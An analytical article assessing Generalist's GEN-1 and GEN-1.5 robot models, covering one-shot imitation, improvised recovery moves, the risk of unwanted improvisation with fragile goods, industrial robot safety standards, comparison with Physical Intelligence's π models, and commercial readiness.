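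Later methods widened the range. *Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2024) converted images and movements into short sequences of symbols. A large pretrained transformer, the type of network behind language models, could then continue the pattern for a new scene. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) trained a transformer to continue such patterns using the robot's raw images and movements. The training data had 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks built from six basic motions.

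*One-Shot Dual-Arm Imitation Learning* (Wang and Johns, 2025) showed that a robot can do precise work without a general understanding of the task. The two-armed robot lined up its grippers with the objects as in the demonstration, then replayed the recorded movements. It learned six tasks this way, each from a single demonstration with no further training. But a replay can't adjust if a lid slips halfway through, whereas GEN-1.5 keeps using new camera images as it works and can correct its movements.

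Generalist also had a narrower version, described in *The Robots Build Now, Too*, in which a person builds a small Lego structure and the robot copies it. The company calculates that three bricks in four colours allow 99,840 structures, but they are all variations of one task, and it hadn't tested the model on anything else.

Earlier robot models had also learned from one example, but Generalist says GEN-1.5 is the first it knows of to do so across a broad range of dexterous tasks, after pretraining that wasn't designed for it. That seems fair, although ten short tasks are a small sample of a broad range.

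Other researchers have since made progress with far less data. *ContextFlow* (September 2026) used 1,318 recordings of 25 task configurations on real robots. On configurations it hadn't trained on, its policy matched large vision-language-action models (VLAs) fine-tuned for each task. *JEPA-ICL* (November 2026) gave its policy a video of a person as the demonstration. For tasks outside its pretraining data, though, the policy was first fine-tuned on ten robot demonstrations per task, whereas GEN-1.5 had no such fine-tuning in its one-shot tests.

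## Can GEN-1 improvise, and is that always wanted?

An hour of robot data can't include everything that might go wrong with a job. While filming GEN-1 assembling kits of car parts, Generalist's staff hit the robot with a hockey stick. A washer ended up askew in one gripper. The other gripper turned it in mid-air, and the robot then put it into its slot. Barry, who was holding the camera, told Automated that this move wasn't in the data.

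### Saving a washer

Normally in this task, one gripper sets the washer on a shelf and the other moves it from there to the slot. Generalist describes several ways GEN-1 recovers if a bump leaves the washer in a bad grip.

The robot can put the washer down and pick it up again. A washer on a flat surface stays still, so the gripper can open completely and grip it in a better spot.

It can also push the washer partway into the slot, which then holds the washer while the fingers loosen, shift and close again. Roboticists call this *extrinsic dexterity*, which means using something outside the hand, such as an edge, a surface or gravity, to make up for what the fingers can't do. Regripping the washer in the slot saves a trip back to the shelf, but the washer has to go in far enough to stay put, at an angle that doesn't jam it.

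The robot can also use its other hand, as it did after the blow from the hockey stick. Each gripper can only open and close, but one can hold the washer while the other turns it, roughly as a person would with a thumb and two fingers. Nothing supports the washer from below, so a small error by either gripper can make it fall.

In its launch post, Generalist quotes the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. The washer example fits that description well.

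Generalist gives no such detail about how GEN-1 recovers when handling cloth. SiliconANGLE mentions shirts that curl up or flip inside out, but these seem to be the reporter's examples, not test results. Mistakes with cloth are easier to fix than mistakes with a washer over a tight slot, because a robot can usually spread out a badly folded shirt and start again without damaging it.

GEN-0 had already shown similar behaviour. In an essay on the subject, Generalist describes four cases:

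- The robot caught a slipping washer, then nudged it twice to get it into a tight foam slot.
- It flipped over a box of accessories, caught it in the same hand and patted it down into the lid.
- It used its other finger to finish folding in a cardboard tray.
- It pushed a Tic Tac container away from the wall of a bin to make room for its fingers.

Generalist claims only that these cases go "just a little more" beyond what one would expect from the post-training data.

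Barry compares this with the door-opening behaviour he helped build for Boston Dynamics' robot Spot. Engineers wrote a separate controller for each stage of opening a door, and each controller worked from a limited range of starting positions. Roboticists picture such a range as a funnel, because a robot that starts anywhere inside it ends up in the same place, ready for the next controller. A robot knocked out of the funnel has no instructions for getting back in. Barry said that the funnel of a model like GEN-1 is "just wildly bigger".

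### Knowledge that people can't write down

These moves draw on what Generalist calls physical commonsense, a feel for forces and contact that people use without noticing. To take a book from a tightly packed shelf, people might nudge it sideways to make room for their fingers or slide it to the edge before lifting it, but few could write down how hard to push.

Related ideas date back decades. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi described *tacit knowledge*, which people gain only by doing something, such as riding a bicycle, and find hard to put into words. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that the skills evolution refined first, such as moving and handling things, are the hardest to reproduce in machines. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. Generalist concludes that a model has to learn physical commonsense from recordings of physical work, because engineers can't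 program it and the model can't get it from internet text.

Polanyi's argument is a good reason to learn from examples, but a recording may not contain what the person knew. If the data hands don't measure force, the model has to detect a slipping bag by sight, perhaps too late.

### Were the moves really absent from the training data?

Generalist writes that GEN-1's recoveries are "well outside the training distribution". A *training distribution* is the range of situations and movements in a model's training data, and how common each one is. Generalist doesn't say whether it means the hour of robot data for the task or the half million hours of human recordings. The claim is trivially true of the human recordings in one sense, because they contain no robots and anything GEN-1 does with a robot arm is therefore new.

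Generalist is very probably right if it means that the moves were absent from the task data. The best evidence is a story about an early model. Staff had taught a robot to pick up a small bag with its left hand and shake it, and in one attempt it used its right hand instead. Zeng was sure that somebody had demonstrated this, but he spent the following week watching every minute of the task's recordings and found no right-handed example. Nobody has described a similar check for the washer. Barry told Automated "I can't prove it to you", because the dataset had become too large for anyone to watch.

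If Generalist means that the moves were absent from all of GEN-1's data, it is probably wrong, at least about the washer. People who wear data hands work with pincers much like the robot's, so they can't roll a washer between their fingertips either. They must often put things down to get a better grip, brace them against an edge or use the other hand. If each person did one of these things only once every ten minutes, half a million hours of recordings would contain three million examples.

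Castellanos gave Mitchell an explanation of this kind. She said that "a certain amount of recovery data" is already in place even when the task data has none, and that the model learned from other interactions in the company's huge dataset how to recover. She also described a sweeping robot that used its brush with the other hand, a behaviour that she said "just came out of nowhere". The two remarks are compatible if she meant that the behaviour was nowhere in the task data.

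Checking a sample of the recordings couldn't rule out that the dataset contains a particular move. If someone watched 1,000 randomly chosen hours without seeing the move, they could be 95% confident that it occurs less than about three times per 1,000 hours, which still allows for up to about 1,500 examples in the whole dataset.

GEN-1 is most likely combining familiar moves in a new situation. The people in the recordings have surely passed small parts from hand to hand and pushed things into slots, though perhaps never with this washer and this slot. The model still has to pick a suitable move and carry it out with an unfamiliar pair of arms while the washer is slipping. This is useful, and much of what people call improvisation is similar.

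If this reading is right, GEN-1 should recover best from mishaps that are common in manual work, such as dropped parts and crooked grips. It should do worse with mishaps that happen only to robots, such as a joint reaching its limit, because nobody in the human recordings had to deal with them. Generalist hasn't published a comparison of the two.

### A banana and a dustpan

The evidence for GEN-1.5 is stronger, because Generalist searched the pretraining data for similar tasks. Staff fine-tuned the model on five minutes of human demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot other tools. According to Generalist, the robot used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it instead lifted the block with the pan and dumped it into the bowl.

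The banana example is less impressive than the dustpan one, because a policy that ignored what was in its gripper and repeated the demonstrated sweep could look much the same if the banana was about as long as the brush. Repeating the sweep can't explain the dustpan example, because the robot moved differently and touched the block in a different way.

To find the closest examples in pretraining, Generalist ran a *nearest-neighbour* language search over 1,891,392 scenes. It had described a tool of this kind in its GEN-0 post. Software turns the text label of each recording into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the search text and returns the recordings whose lists are closest. A common measure of closeness is

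$$\text{similarity}(q, s) = \frac{q \cdot s}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the search text and $s$ is the list for a scene. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Such a search would probably find a recording labelled "lift a block with a dustpan and tip it into a bowl" if one existed. Generalist reports that even the closest matches barely resembled the task, so probably no one had deliberately recorded it.

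But the search compares descriptions, not movements. Emptying a dustpan into a bin is an ordinary household action, but it might be labelled only "cleaning the kitchen". Scooping flour and lifting a pancake with a spatula are related movements with quite different labels. The robot may well have combined several such movements.

The number of scenes also limits what the search can rule out. Generalist doesn't say how long each scene is. If the scenes covered half a million hours, they would average about 16 minutes, and a short label would leave out most of what happened in each. One-minute scenes could be labeled more precisely, but they would cover only 6% of those hours.

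GEN-1.5 also departed from its fine-tuning data in other ways.

| What the fine-tuning data contained | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Brushing a block with one particular hand | Brushed with either hand |
| Twisting a jar lid with one hand | Sometimes used both hands |
| Putting a block into an open bowl | Removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, and sometimes put it back afterwards |
| Putting one block into one bowl | Sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category |

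The model in the paper example had been fine-tuned for only one gradient step. Generalist finds that GEN-1.5 improvises more often than GEN-1 did, and that the behaviour is stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. The company suggests that lightly fine-tuned models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. That explanation is sensible, but it also implies that the improvised moves come largely from the pretraining data, which makes it harder to argue that the data contained nothing like them.

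Generalist doesn't report how many attempts it took to see any of these behaviours. Staff are naturally more likely to remember and film an attempt in which the robot puts the paper back than one in which it pushes the block against the paper until someone stops it.

### How to measure it

GEN-1's 99% success rate doesn't reveal how well it recovers. Suppose that something goes wrong during a fraction $e$ of attempts, and that the robot recovers from a fraction $r$ of those mishaps. Its success rate is then

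$$s = 1 - e(1 - r)$$

A robot that makes a mistake with 2% of boxes and recovers half the time succeeds 99% of the time, as does a robot that makes a mistake with half of its boxes and recovers 98% of the time. Barry said people resemble the second robot because their aim isn't especially accurate, but they almost always finish a task by trying again.

To measure $r$, testers have to cause the mishaps themselves. In the washer task, they could turn the washer by 10, 20 or 40 degrees in the gripper, knock it onto the table, or block the slot. They would introduce these disturbances at a fixed point in the task, in random order, and record whether the robot finished without help, how long it took and whether it damaged anything. Increasingly large disturbances would show the point at which the robot stops recovering, which is the edge of Barry's funnel.

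The test could be fairly short. If the robot recovered from 34 of 40 disturbances, its true recovery rate would probably be between 71% and 93%. With 170 recoveries out of 200, the range would narrow to 79% to 89%. Even the hockey stick at GTC could have served as an informal test if Generalist had published a count of the recoveries.

Comparing GEN-1 with a model trained from scratch would show how much of its ability to recover comes from pretraining. Generalist's existing from-scratch model isn't suitable because it folded only 13% of undisturbed boxes correctly, so it would fail most tests whether or not it could recover. A fairer comparison would use a from-scratch model trained on enough task data to do the undisturbed task about as well as GEN-1. If GEN-1 still recovered much more often, pretraining would be the likely reason.

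Researchers could test the recombination theory by pretraining two smaller models, one on ordinary recordings and one on the same recordings without any hand-to-hand regrasping. If only the first used its other hand to save a washer, the move would have come from the regrasping examples in the data. Finding all the recordings to remove would be difficult, since a search by label would miss most of them. It would be easier to start by counting recoveries in models with different amounts of pretraining. Generalist already compared the success rates of such models in blind robot tests for GEN-0.

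### When the robot shouldn't shake the bag

Generalist warns that improvised moves such as shaking a bag, reorganising misplaced items and reaching for falling objects can be a liability. The company argues that success depends on the task and the user, and perhaps most of all on what the robot should not do.

The robot that shook a snagged plush toy into its bag, as Forbes described, did exactly what a good worker would do. The same shake could be a mistake if the bag contained something fragile. If a gripper moves back and forth $f$ times a second, up to a distance $A$ from the middle, its highest speed and acceleration are

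$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad a = (2\pi f)^2 A$$

At three shakes a second and a distance of 5 centimetres, the speed reaches 0.94 metres a second and the acceleration 17.8 metres per second squared, almost twice that of gravity. Hitting something hard at that speed is equivalent to falling onto it from 4.5 centimetres. A plush toy would be fine, but an egg could crack, and a thin glass vial could crack after a few shakes.

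The robot might not notice a cracked vial, because at the bottom of a bag it can look much like an intact one. If the company used reinforcement learning and scored only whether the vial was in the bag, practice would make the robot more likely to shake the bag.

Whether to shake depends on facts that only the customer has. Suppose a worker's help with a snagged bag costs 50 cents and a broken vial costs 20 dollars. Even if shaking always freed the vial, it would be worthwhile only if it broke fewer than one vial in 40 ($0.50/20 = 0.025$). For a two-dollar toy, the limit would be one in four. The camera images don't contain these prices, and they may not show what is inside an opaque package.

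GEN-1.5's other improvisations could also cause trouble. Sorting blocks by colour is harmless in a demonstration, but a robot that rearranged a kit of car parts could hold up an assembly line. The paper over a bowl might be there to keep out dust, or to tell people not to use the bowl. Reaching for a falling object is risky if a person reaches for it too, and more so if the robot is holding a box cutter, one of the tools Generalist discusses in its July post.

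Imitation alone is a poor way to teach a robot what to avoid, because demonstrations don't show what people decided against doing. Barry told Automated that the robot gets no "Don't do that" from the data. Engineers could add recordings in which people set snagged bags aside for inspection. More fine-tuning might also suppress the shaking, if GEN-1.5's behaviour is a guide, but it could suppress useful recoveries too.

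### Protecting people, and protecting the goods

The most established safeguards limit the robot's movement, whatever its policy does. ISO published a thorough revision of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that every robot application must have an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that keeps the robot to 250 millimetres a second or less. The standard has also been harmonised in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal safety requirements it covers.

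For robots that work beside people without a fence, the standard sets limits on force and pressure. It distinguishes between a robot that pushes someone's arm aside and one that traps a hand against a table, where the person can't move away. Pressure matters most at sharp edges, including those of tools and workpieces. The revision also creates a class with lighter requirements for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it specifies how to measure these robots' maximum force.

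The stops and speed limits have to be much more reliable than GEN-1. By default, the protective stop and reduced-speed function must reach "performance level d", which under a related standard means less than a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure per hour. GEN-1 would fail about three times an hour if it folded boxes without a break. Most of those failures would only spoil a box, but the comparison shows why engineers don't rely on the policy to keep people safe.

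Improvisation makes the standard harder to apply. A designer can assess the edges of a known gripper and the parts it normally handles, but a robot that picks up a dustpan unprompted adds an edge the assessment may have missed. A robot that switches hands may also reach somewhere nobody expected. Limits on the arm's speed and range still apply, but a pressure limit worked out for a rounded gripper may not be enough for a sharp tool.

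The standard's force limits also do little to protect the fragile vial. Shaking a bag that weighs 100 grams takes a peak force of about 1.8 newtons ($0.1 \times 17.8$) on top of its weight, which would hardly bother a person. The reduced-speed function would make the shake gentler, with impacts equivalent to a fall of about 3 millimetres, but robots don't run at reduced speed all the time.

To have the right reason for not shaking the vial, a robot would need to recognise that the contents are fragile. Roboticists call this kind of judgement *semantic safety* because it depends on what objects are and what they are for. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests it by asking AI models to judge which actions would be undesirable for a robot to take. A test with written answers wouldn't transfer easily to GEN-1, which outputs movements. Testers would have to present the robot with the vial, either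 physically or in a realistic simulation, and see what it did.

Training on user preferences could adapt the robot to a particular customer. In the usual method, people watch pairs of attempts and choose the one they prefer, and a second model learns a score $R$ for each attempt such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If a customer who packs vials preferred setting the bag aside to shaking it in nine out of ten comparisons, the two actions' scores would differ by about 2.2 ($\ln 9$), and reinforcement learning would steer the policy towards setting the bag aside. A toy company would prefer shaking it, so one set of preferences couldn't serve both customers unless the model was also given the customer's identity.

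Generalist hasn't described using any of these three safeguards (force limits, semantic safety tests and training on user preferences) with GEN-1. In its launch post, the company says it aims to improve its alignment methods and steer models towards the behaviour users want. It also mentions human guidance and reinforcement learning, which could include user preferences, though it doesn't say so. The GEN-1.5 post reports more frequent improvisation and describes no safeguards. Collaborative arms such as those from Universal Robots have their own speed and force limits, so the physical protection may not depend on Generalist at all.

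A customer with fragile goods would therefore have to test for unwanted moves directly. As with success rates, the customer would have to snag 299 bags on purpose and see no shakes to show that the robot shakes fewer than one snagged bag in a hundred.

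## How does GEN-1 compare with other companies' robot models?

GEN-1's launch post directly compares it with another company's models only once, on folding a box, which GEN-1 did almost three times as fast. Success rates are harder to compare because each company chooses its own tasks and success criteria. Physical Intelligence is the natural place to start because it is also building a general-purpose model, and *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* calls it the most prolific lab in documenting its methods.

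### Practice on laundry, coffee and boxes

Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6 in November 2025, the same month as GEN-0. Its main advance was RECAP, a training method that lets a model learn from its good and bad attempts. Amin and colleagues started with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task and then let it practise. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and an expert sometimes took over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.

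A second model learned to estimate how much time was left until the task was done. If $R(o)$ is that estimate for observation $o$, the advantage of a movement that lasts $N$ seconds is

$$A = R(o_t) - R(o_{t+N}) - N$$

Suppose the estimate falls from 20 seconds to 15 during one second of movement. The advantage is $20 - 15 - 1 = 4$, so the movement put the robot 4 seconds ahead of schedule. A fumbled grasp might leave the estimate at 20, which gives an advantage of −1. RECAP trains the policy on both movements, with a label in the input that marks each as good or bad. When the robot is working, the policy always gets the "good" label.

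Physical Intelligence tested its model on three versions of laundry folding, and the success rate depended heavily on the version. It stayed below 90% for button-up shirts, one of the hardest of 11 types of clothing, and was above 90% for T-shirts and shorts pulled from a basket. It reached 97% for a single orange T-shirt that always started flat in the same position, even though the collar had to end up centred and facing up. If Physical Intelligence had published only the orange T-shirt result, its model would look about as reliable as GEN-1, whose run of 86 shirts is consistent with a success rate of 97%.

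Practice more than doubled the number of button-up shirts folded and double espressos made per hour, and roughly halved the failures. The robot also made coffee for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These runs are impressive, but they aren't equivalent to GEN-1's runs of 200 boxes. If each espresso took the test's limit of 200 seconds, the robot could make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and a policy with a 90% success rate would fail about 23 of them. That policy would have almost no chance of succeeding 200 times in a row.

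π\*0.6 also needed far more practice than GEN-1's hour of robot data would allow. For box assembly, the researchers collected 960 attempts in each of two rounds, 360 of them with human corrections. If an attempt took three minutes, that comes to 96 hours. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts took at most about 33 hours. Both totals leave out the original demonstrations.

### The last millimetre

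In March 2026, Physical Intelligence published a faster way for robots to practise the hardest few seconds of a job. Xu and colleagues kept the large model's weights fixed and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposed. The small network could learn within hours because its input was a compressed summary of the information the large model had extracted from the camera images.

Besides the Ethernet cable, the robot practised plugging in a charger, threading a zip tie and driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver. The screwdriver's tip was 10 centimetres from the gripper, so a tilt of one degree moved the tip by 1.7 millimetres. Practice raised the success rate on the hardest phase of the screw task from 20% to 65%. The success rate for the whole task was lower because the robot could also fail while picking things up.

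Each task took 1 to 10 hours of teleoperated demonstrations and 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data. With the Ethernet cable, the robot also learned to press and wiggle the connector when it caught on the port, which no demonstration had shown. This is a small example of what Generalist calls improvisation. The robot learned it from practice, whereas Generalist attributes GEN-1's recoveries largely to pretraining.

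The 65% success rate isn't directly comparable with GEN-1's 99% for folding boxes, which doesn't require this kind of precision. GEN-1 has tightened bolts with a power screwdriver, but Generalist hasn't published a success rate for that task.

### One model for many jobs

π0.7 followed on 16 April 2026, two weeks after GEN-1. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion parameters that can make espresso, fold laundry, build boxes, peel vegetables and replace a bin bag, without further training on any one of them. It matched the separate π\*0.6 models that had practised laundry, coffee and boxes, and it completed more boxes and more pieces of varied laundry per hour than they did. Generalist adapts GEN-1 to each task.

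π0.7 hadn't gone without practice data, though. Its training set included recordings of earlier models at work, among them models that had improved through reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained a version without recordings from robot evaluations, it did worse on all the π\*0.6 tasks. Part of what the specialists learned therefore reached π0.7 through its training data.

π0.7 learns from such mixed recordings with the help of labels for speed, quality and mistakes. An operator can then ask for a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. In a test on T-shirts and shorts, the researchers started with the best 30% of the human demonstrations and gradually added worse ones. The model with labels kept improving, while the model without them could get worse. Labels like these might help Generalist with its own problem of robots that copy fumbled grasps, since the model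 could learn from the recovery without treating the fumble as something to imitate.

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, which is the most important difference from GEN-1's published tests. In 14 scenarios, a robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. The researchers counted the share of instructions that the robot followed correctly, which is more lenient than counting finished jobs. A robot that followed 90% of instructions would complete a five-instruction job only 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

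π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy Universal Robots arms, for which its developers had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. This is a fair comparison of first attempts, but the people would presumably have improved with practice. In the demonstrations, which used a smaller robot, people had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

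For longer unfamiliar jobs, a person can talk the robot through each step. According to the paper, π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could follow instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a model that gives those instructions itself, and the robot did about as well without the person. Coaching is Physical Intelligence's counterpart to showing GEN-1.5 a short demonstration. Instructions are easier to give than a recorded demonstration, but a recording can show details of a movement that are hard to describe.

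Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because the dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under other labels. Generalist has the same difficulty with its half million hours of data.

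### Results from working sites

Physical Intelligence has also published figures for its π0.6 model running on other companies' robots. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave Robotics laundry robot running the model at a dry cleaner's worked autonomously 92% of the time. In a warehouse, the model packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

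The 92% is a share of time, so it is weak evidence of how many items came out right. Over an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8% is about 38 minutes of human help. That could be one long repair or a hundred short corrections, and the difference would matter to a laundry owner.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) doesn't specify which version developers get. Its examples include a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab, and a two-armed robot that removes rough edges from parts for its own assembly. The company behind the two-armed robot spent four days improving its model. Some sites had network problems, which are serious when a robot's model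 runs elsewhere. These examples are good evidence that the models adapt to very different machines, but they don't show how reliable the models are.

### Other competitors

Sunday Robotics resembles Generalist most closely in its data, since it also records people with wearable devices instead of using teleoperation. But TWIRL points out that Sunday designs its model for its own robot, while Generalist wants a model for many robots. A success rate from Sunday would therefore measure the robot and the model together. The same problem arises with Figure, which builds humanoids. GEN-1's tasks need two arms at a table, so a humanoid's success at walking around and loading a dishwasher wouldn't show which company's model controls a robot's hands better.

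Skild AI overlaps most with Generalist in learning from demonstrations. Skild trains its model to do this, while GEN-1.5 does it without special training. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far, according to Wallstreetcn. His praise is informed by his knowledge of a rival system, but it isn't a measurement of either one.

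### The published results side by side

The table covers the results from Generalist and Physical Intelligence that come with a usable number.

| Model and type of task | Reported success | New environment? | Task-specific data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1: folding boxes, packing phones, servicing vacuums | 99% | Not reported | About an hour of robot data per task, plus an unknown amount of human data |
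| GEN-1.5: ten short actions, such as opening a zipper | 59% | New object positions | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds |
| π\*0.6: T-shirts and shorts from a basket | Above 90% within 200 seconds | No | Demonstrations and 600 practice attempts |
| π\*0.6: one T-shirt from a fixed position | 97% | No | Demonstrations and 1,200 practice attempts |
| π\*0.6: the folding stage of box assembly | About 90% within 600 seconds | No | Demonstrations and 1,920 practice attempts |
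| π0.6 with practice: hardest phase of driving a screw | 65% | No | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, up to 5 hours of practice |
| π0.7: tasks in its training data | Often above 90% | Varies | None after pretraining |
| π0.7: folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot | 80% | New robot | No laundry data from that robot |
| π0.7: new tasks, or new pairings of task and robot | 60% to 80% | Varies | None collected on purpose |
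| π0.6: working in a laundry | Autonomous 92% of the time | A working business | Not reported |

The percentages in the second column can't be used to rank these models, because the tests differed. GEN-1 scored 99% after training for a particular job, while π0.7 scored 80% on a robot that had never done the job. A model could easily beat the others on one kind of test and trail them on the other. The tests may also have had different time limits. Most of π\*0.6's failures in box assembly happened because it ran out of time, and Generalist doesn't say whether it set a limit for GEN-1.

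The entries in the data column, "none after pretraining" for π0.7 and "about an hour" for GEN-1, are just as hard to compare, because π0.7's pretraining already included the familiar tasks, while GEN-1's included no robot data. For a customer with a completely new job, the useful comparison is between GEN-1 with an hour of data and π0.7's 60% to 80% success rate without any. If 70% is too low, the customer would have to collect data for π0.7 as well.

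The two box-folding results are the closest to a fair comparison. In both, a robot folded flat sheets into boxes, and GEN-1 failed about a tenth as often as π\*0.6. Some of that difference may come from the boxes, which were similar but not identical, and from π\*0.6's sheets, which sometimes stuck together. The difference is still large, and GEN-1's run of more than 200 boxes supports it. However, π0.7 has since beaten π\*0.6 on boxes per hour, so the gap between the two companies' newest models could be smaller.

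### Short and reliable, or long and unfamiliar?

TWIRL concludes that Generalist leads in reliability on short tasks, and Physical Intelligence leads on long tasks and probably in unfamiliar homes. It suggests that this difference comes from how the companies build their models. Physical Intelligence breaks a job into subtasks, which should help with long jobs, while Generalist uses a single model, which should help with quick reactions.

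Results published since GEN-1's launch strengthen the half of the claim about Physical Intelligence. π0.7 worked in six unfamiliar rooms, followed instructions that contradicted its training data, such as to put the dishes in the bin, and used appliances for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. The air fryer experiment also supports TWIRL's explanation, because the robot could do the task only after someone had divided it into steps.

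Generalist's half of the division has held up less clearly. GEN-1 still has the best published record on short, repeated jobs, and the box comparison is the strongest evidence for this. But Physical Intelligence's 97% on the orange T-shirt shows that its models also become very reliable when the task is narrow enough. Physical Intelligence usually chooses harder tasks and reports lower success rates, so part of the apparent division comes from what the two companies chose to measure.

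It is also too early to say that Generalist's design is bad at long jobs. Since April, Generalist has shown new tools and faster learning, but it hasn't published success rates for jobs with many different steps or for work in unfamiliar homes. GEN-1.5 can join two demonstrated tasks, which is a first step toward longer jobs. If Generalist's model did badly in the 14 kitchen and bedroom scenarios, TWIRL's explanation would look much stronger. For now, GEN-1's results could be missing because the model is weak at this work or because Generalist is interested in factory work.

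### Tests that anyone can enter

A shared benchmark would avoid most of these problems because every model would face the same tasks and rules. Several exist as of late 2026. In RoboArena, evaluators at different institutions run two policies on the same type of robot arm without knowing which is which, and the organisers turn their judgements into a ranking. *MESA* (November 2026) is a framework for testing three kinds of generalization: combining skills in new ways (compositional), handling unfamiliar meanings (semantic) and coping with new arrangements in space (spatial).

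Scores on shared tests can be much lower than the ones companies publish for their own tasks. On a public benchmark called MolmoSpaces, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 20.5%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Ash-Droid, a version that Multiverse Computing had made 60% smaller, scored 30.8%. These low scores mostly show how much results depend on who sets the test. Neither they nor GEN-1's 99% score on boxes fully measures what a model can do.

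π0.5 appears in such comparisons because Physical Intelligence released its weights, so other people can test and modify it. It dates from April 2025, though, and says little about π0.7. Generalist hasn't released GEN-1's weights, its launch post gives no benchmark scores, and no GEN model appears to have entered any of these tests.

Many benchmarks test how well a model works on a given robot without extra training, but GEN-1 has to learn about its robot from the task data. Besides getting a copy of GEN-1, the organisers would need to let every model train on the same hour of recordings before the test. GEN-1.5 would be easier to include if the rules let each model see one demonstration.

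A customer with access to both companies' models could run a smaller comparison without waiting for a benchmark. It could record one hour of robot data on its own task, give the recordings to both models, and have someone score the attempts without knowing which model controlled the robot. The result would apply only to that task, but both models would have had the same robot, data and definition of success.

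## Is GEN-1 ready for commercial work?

GEN-1 is probably ready for some short, repetitive jobs in which a failed item is cheap and easy to remove, but nobody has published results from a customer's site to confirm this. Generalist claims more in its launch post, writing that GEN-1 "unlocks commercial viability across a broad range of applications". Barry was more careful when he spoke to Automated that month, pointing out that "99% is not 99.99%" and saying he saw "glimpses" of commercial viability.

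Union Square Ventures, one of Generalist's investors, calls "reliability at speed" the key measure of commercial viability. Reliability and speed are connected because a faster robot with the same failure rate per attempt fails more often per hour, and somebody may have to deal with each failure.

### Three failures an hour

If GEN-1 folds a box every 12.1 seconds without a break and fails on 1% of boxes, it will fail about three times an hour, or 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

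This is tolerable if the robot can drop the failed box into a bin and carry on. Assuming a cardboard blank costs 50 cents, 24 failures per shift waste 12 dollars of cardboard, plus about five minutes of folding time. The robot, or a camera further along, still has to recognise the bad box. Otherwise the box will cause trouble at the next station.

It is much worse if each failure jams the line until a person clears it. If folding takes $T$ seconds, a fraction $f$ of boxes fail and each failure stops work for $D$ seconds, the output is

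$$\text{good boxes per hour} = \frac{3600\,(1-f)}{T + fD}$$

The table uses GEN-1's folding time and a five-minute stop. The 98.5% in the first row is the lower bound from GEN-1's run of 200 boxes.

| Success rate | Failures in eight hours of folding | Good boxes per hour if the robot discards failures | Good boxes per hour if each failure stops the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 36 | 293 | 214 |
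| 99% | 24 | 295 | 236 |
| 99.9% | 2.4 | 297 | 290 |
| 99.99% | 0.24 | 297 | 297 |

If failed boxes are discarded, the success rate hardly affects output in this range. If failures cause jams, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time loses a fifth of its output. The loss is larger when several such robots work in a row and any of them can stop the whole line. With ten robots, stoppages would add an average of 30 seconds per box, and the line would handle only about 86 boxes an hour.

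A small stock of finished boxes can keep the next station running through some of these stops. If that station uses 220 boxes an hour, 19 spare boxes will last through a five-minute jam. The robot then needs about 14 minutes to rebuild the stock, and at a 99% success rate it runs for 20 minutes between jams on average. Some jams will come before the stock is rebuilt, so the factory would want more than 19 spare boxes.

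Failures can cost much more when the goods are expensive. At 15.5 seconds per phone, GEN-1 would fail on about 2.3 phones an hour. If one failure in ten scratched a 500-dollar phone, the damage would average about 116 dollars an hour, far more than a packer's wage. A buyer can't tell whether failures in phone packing would be cheap or expensive without knowing what happens when GEN-1 fails.

The real cycle is also longer than the folding time. If fetching a blank and putting the box away took another 8 seconds, the robot would fail less often, under twice an hour, but it would also make far fewer boxes, about 179 an hour.

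### Setting up a job and paying for it

For each new product, a buyer has to allow time for collecting the hour of robot data, making any recordings with data hands, training and a test run. Barry's overnight repair of the hose task changed only one step of a job that already mostly worked, so a whole new product could easily take several days. Going back to an old product should be much quicker, because engineers can presumably reload the weights they saved.

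GEN-1.5 can start on some new tasks within seconds, but even after five minutes of data it would fail about one in six attempts. This performance is good enough to test whether a task is feasible, but not to run a shift without help.

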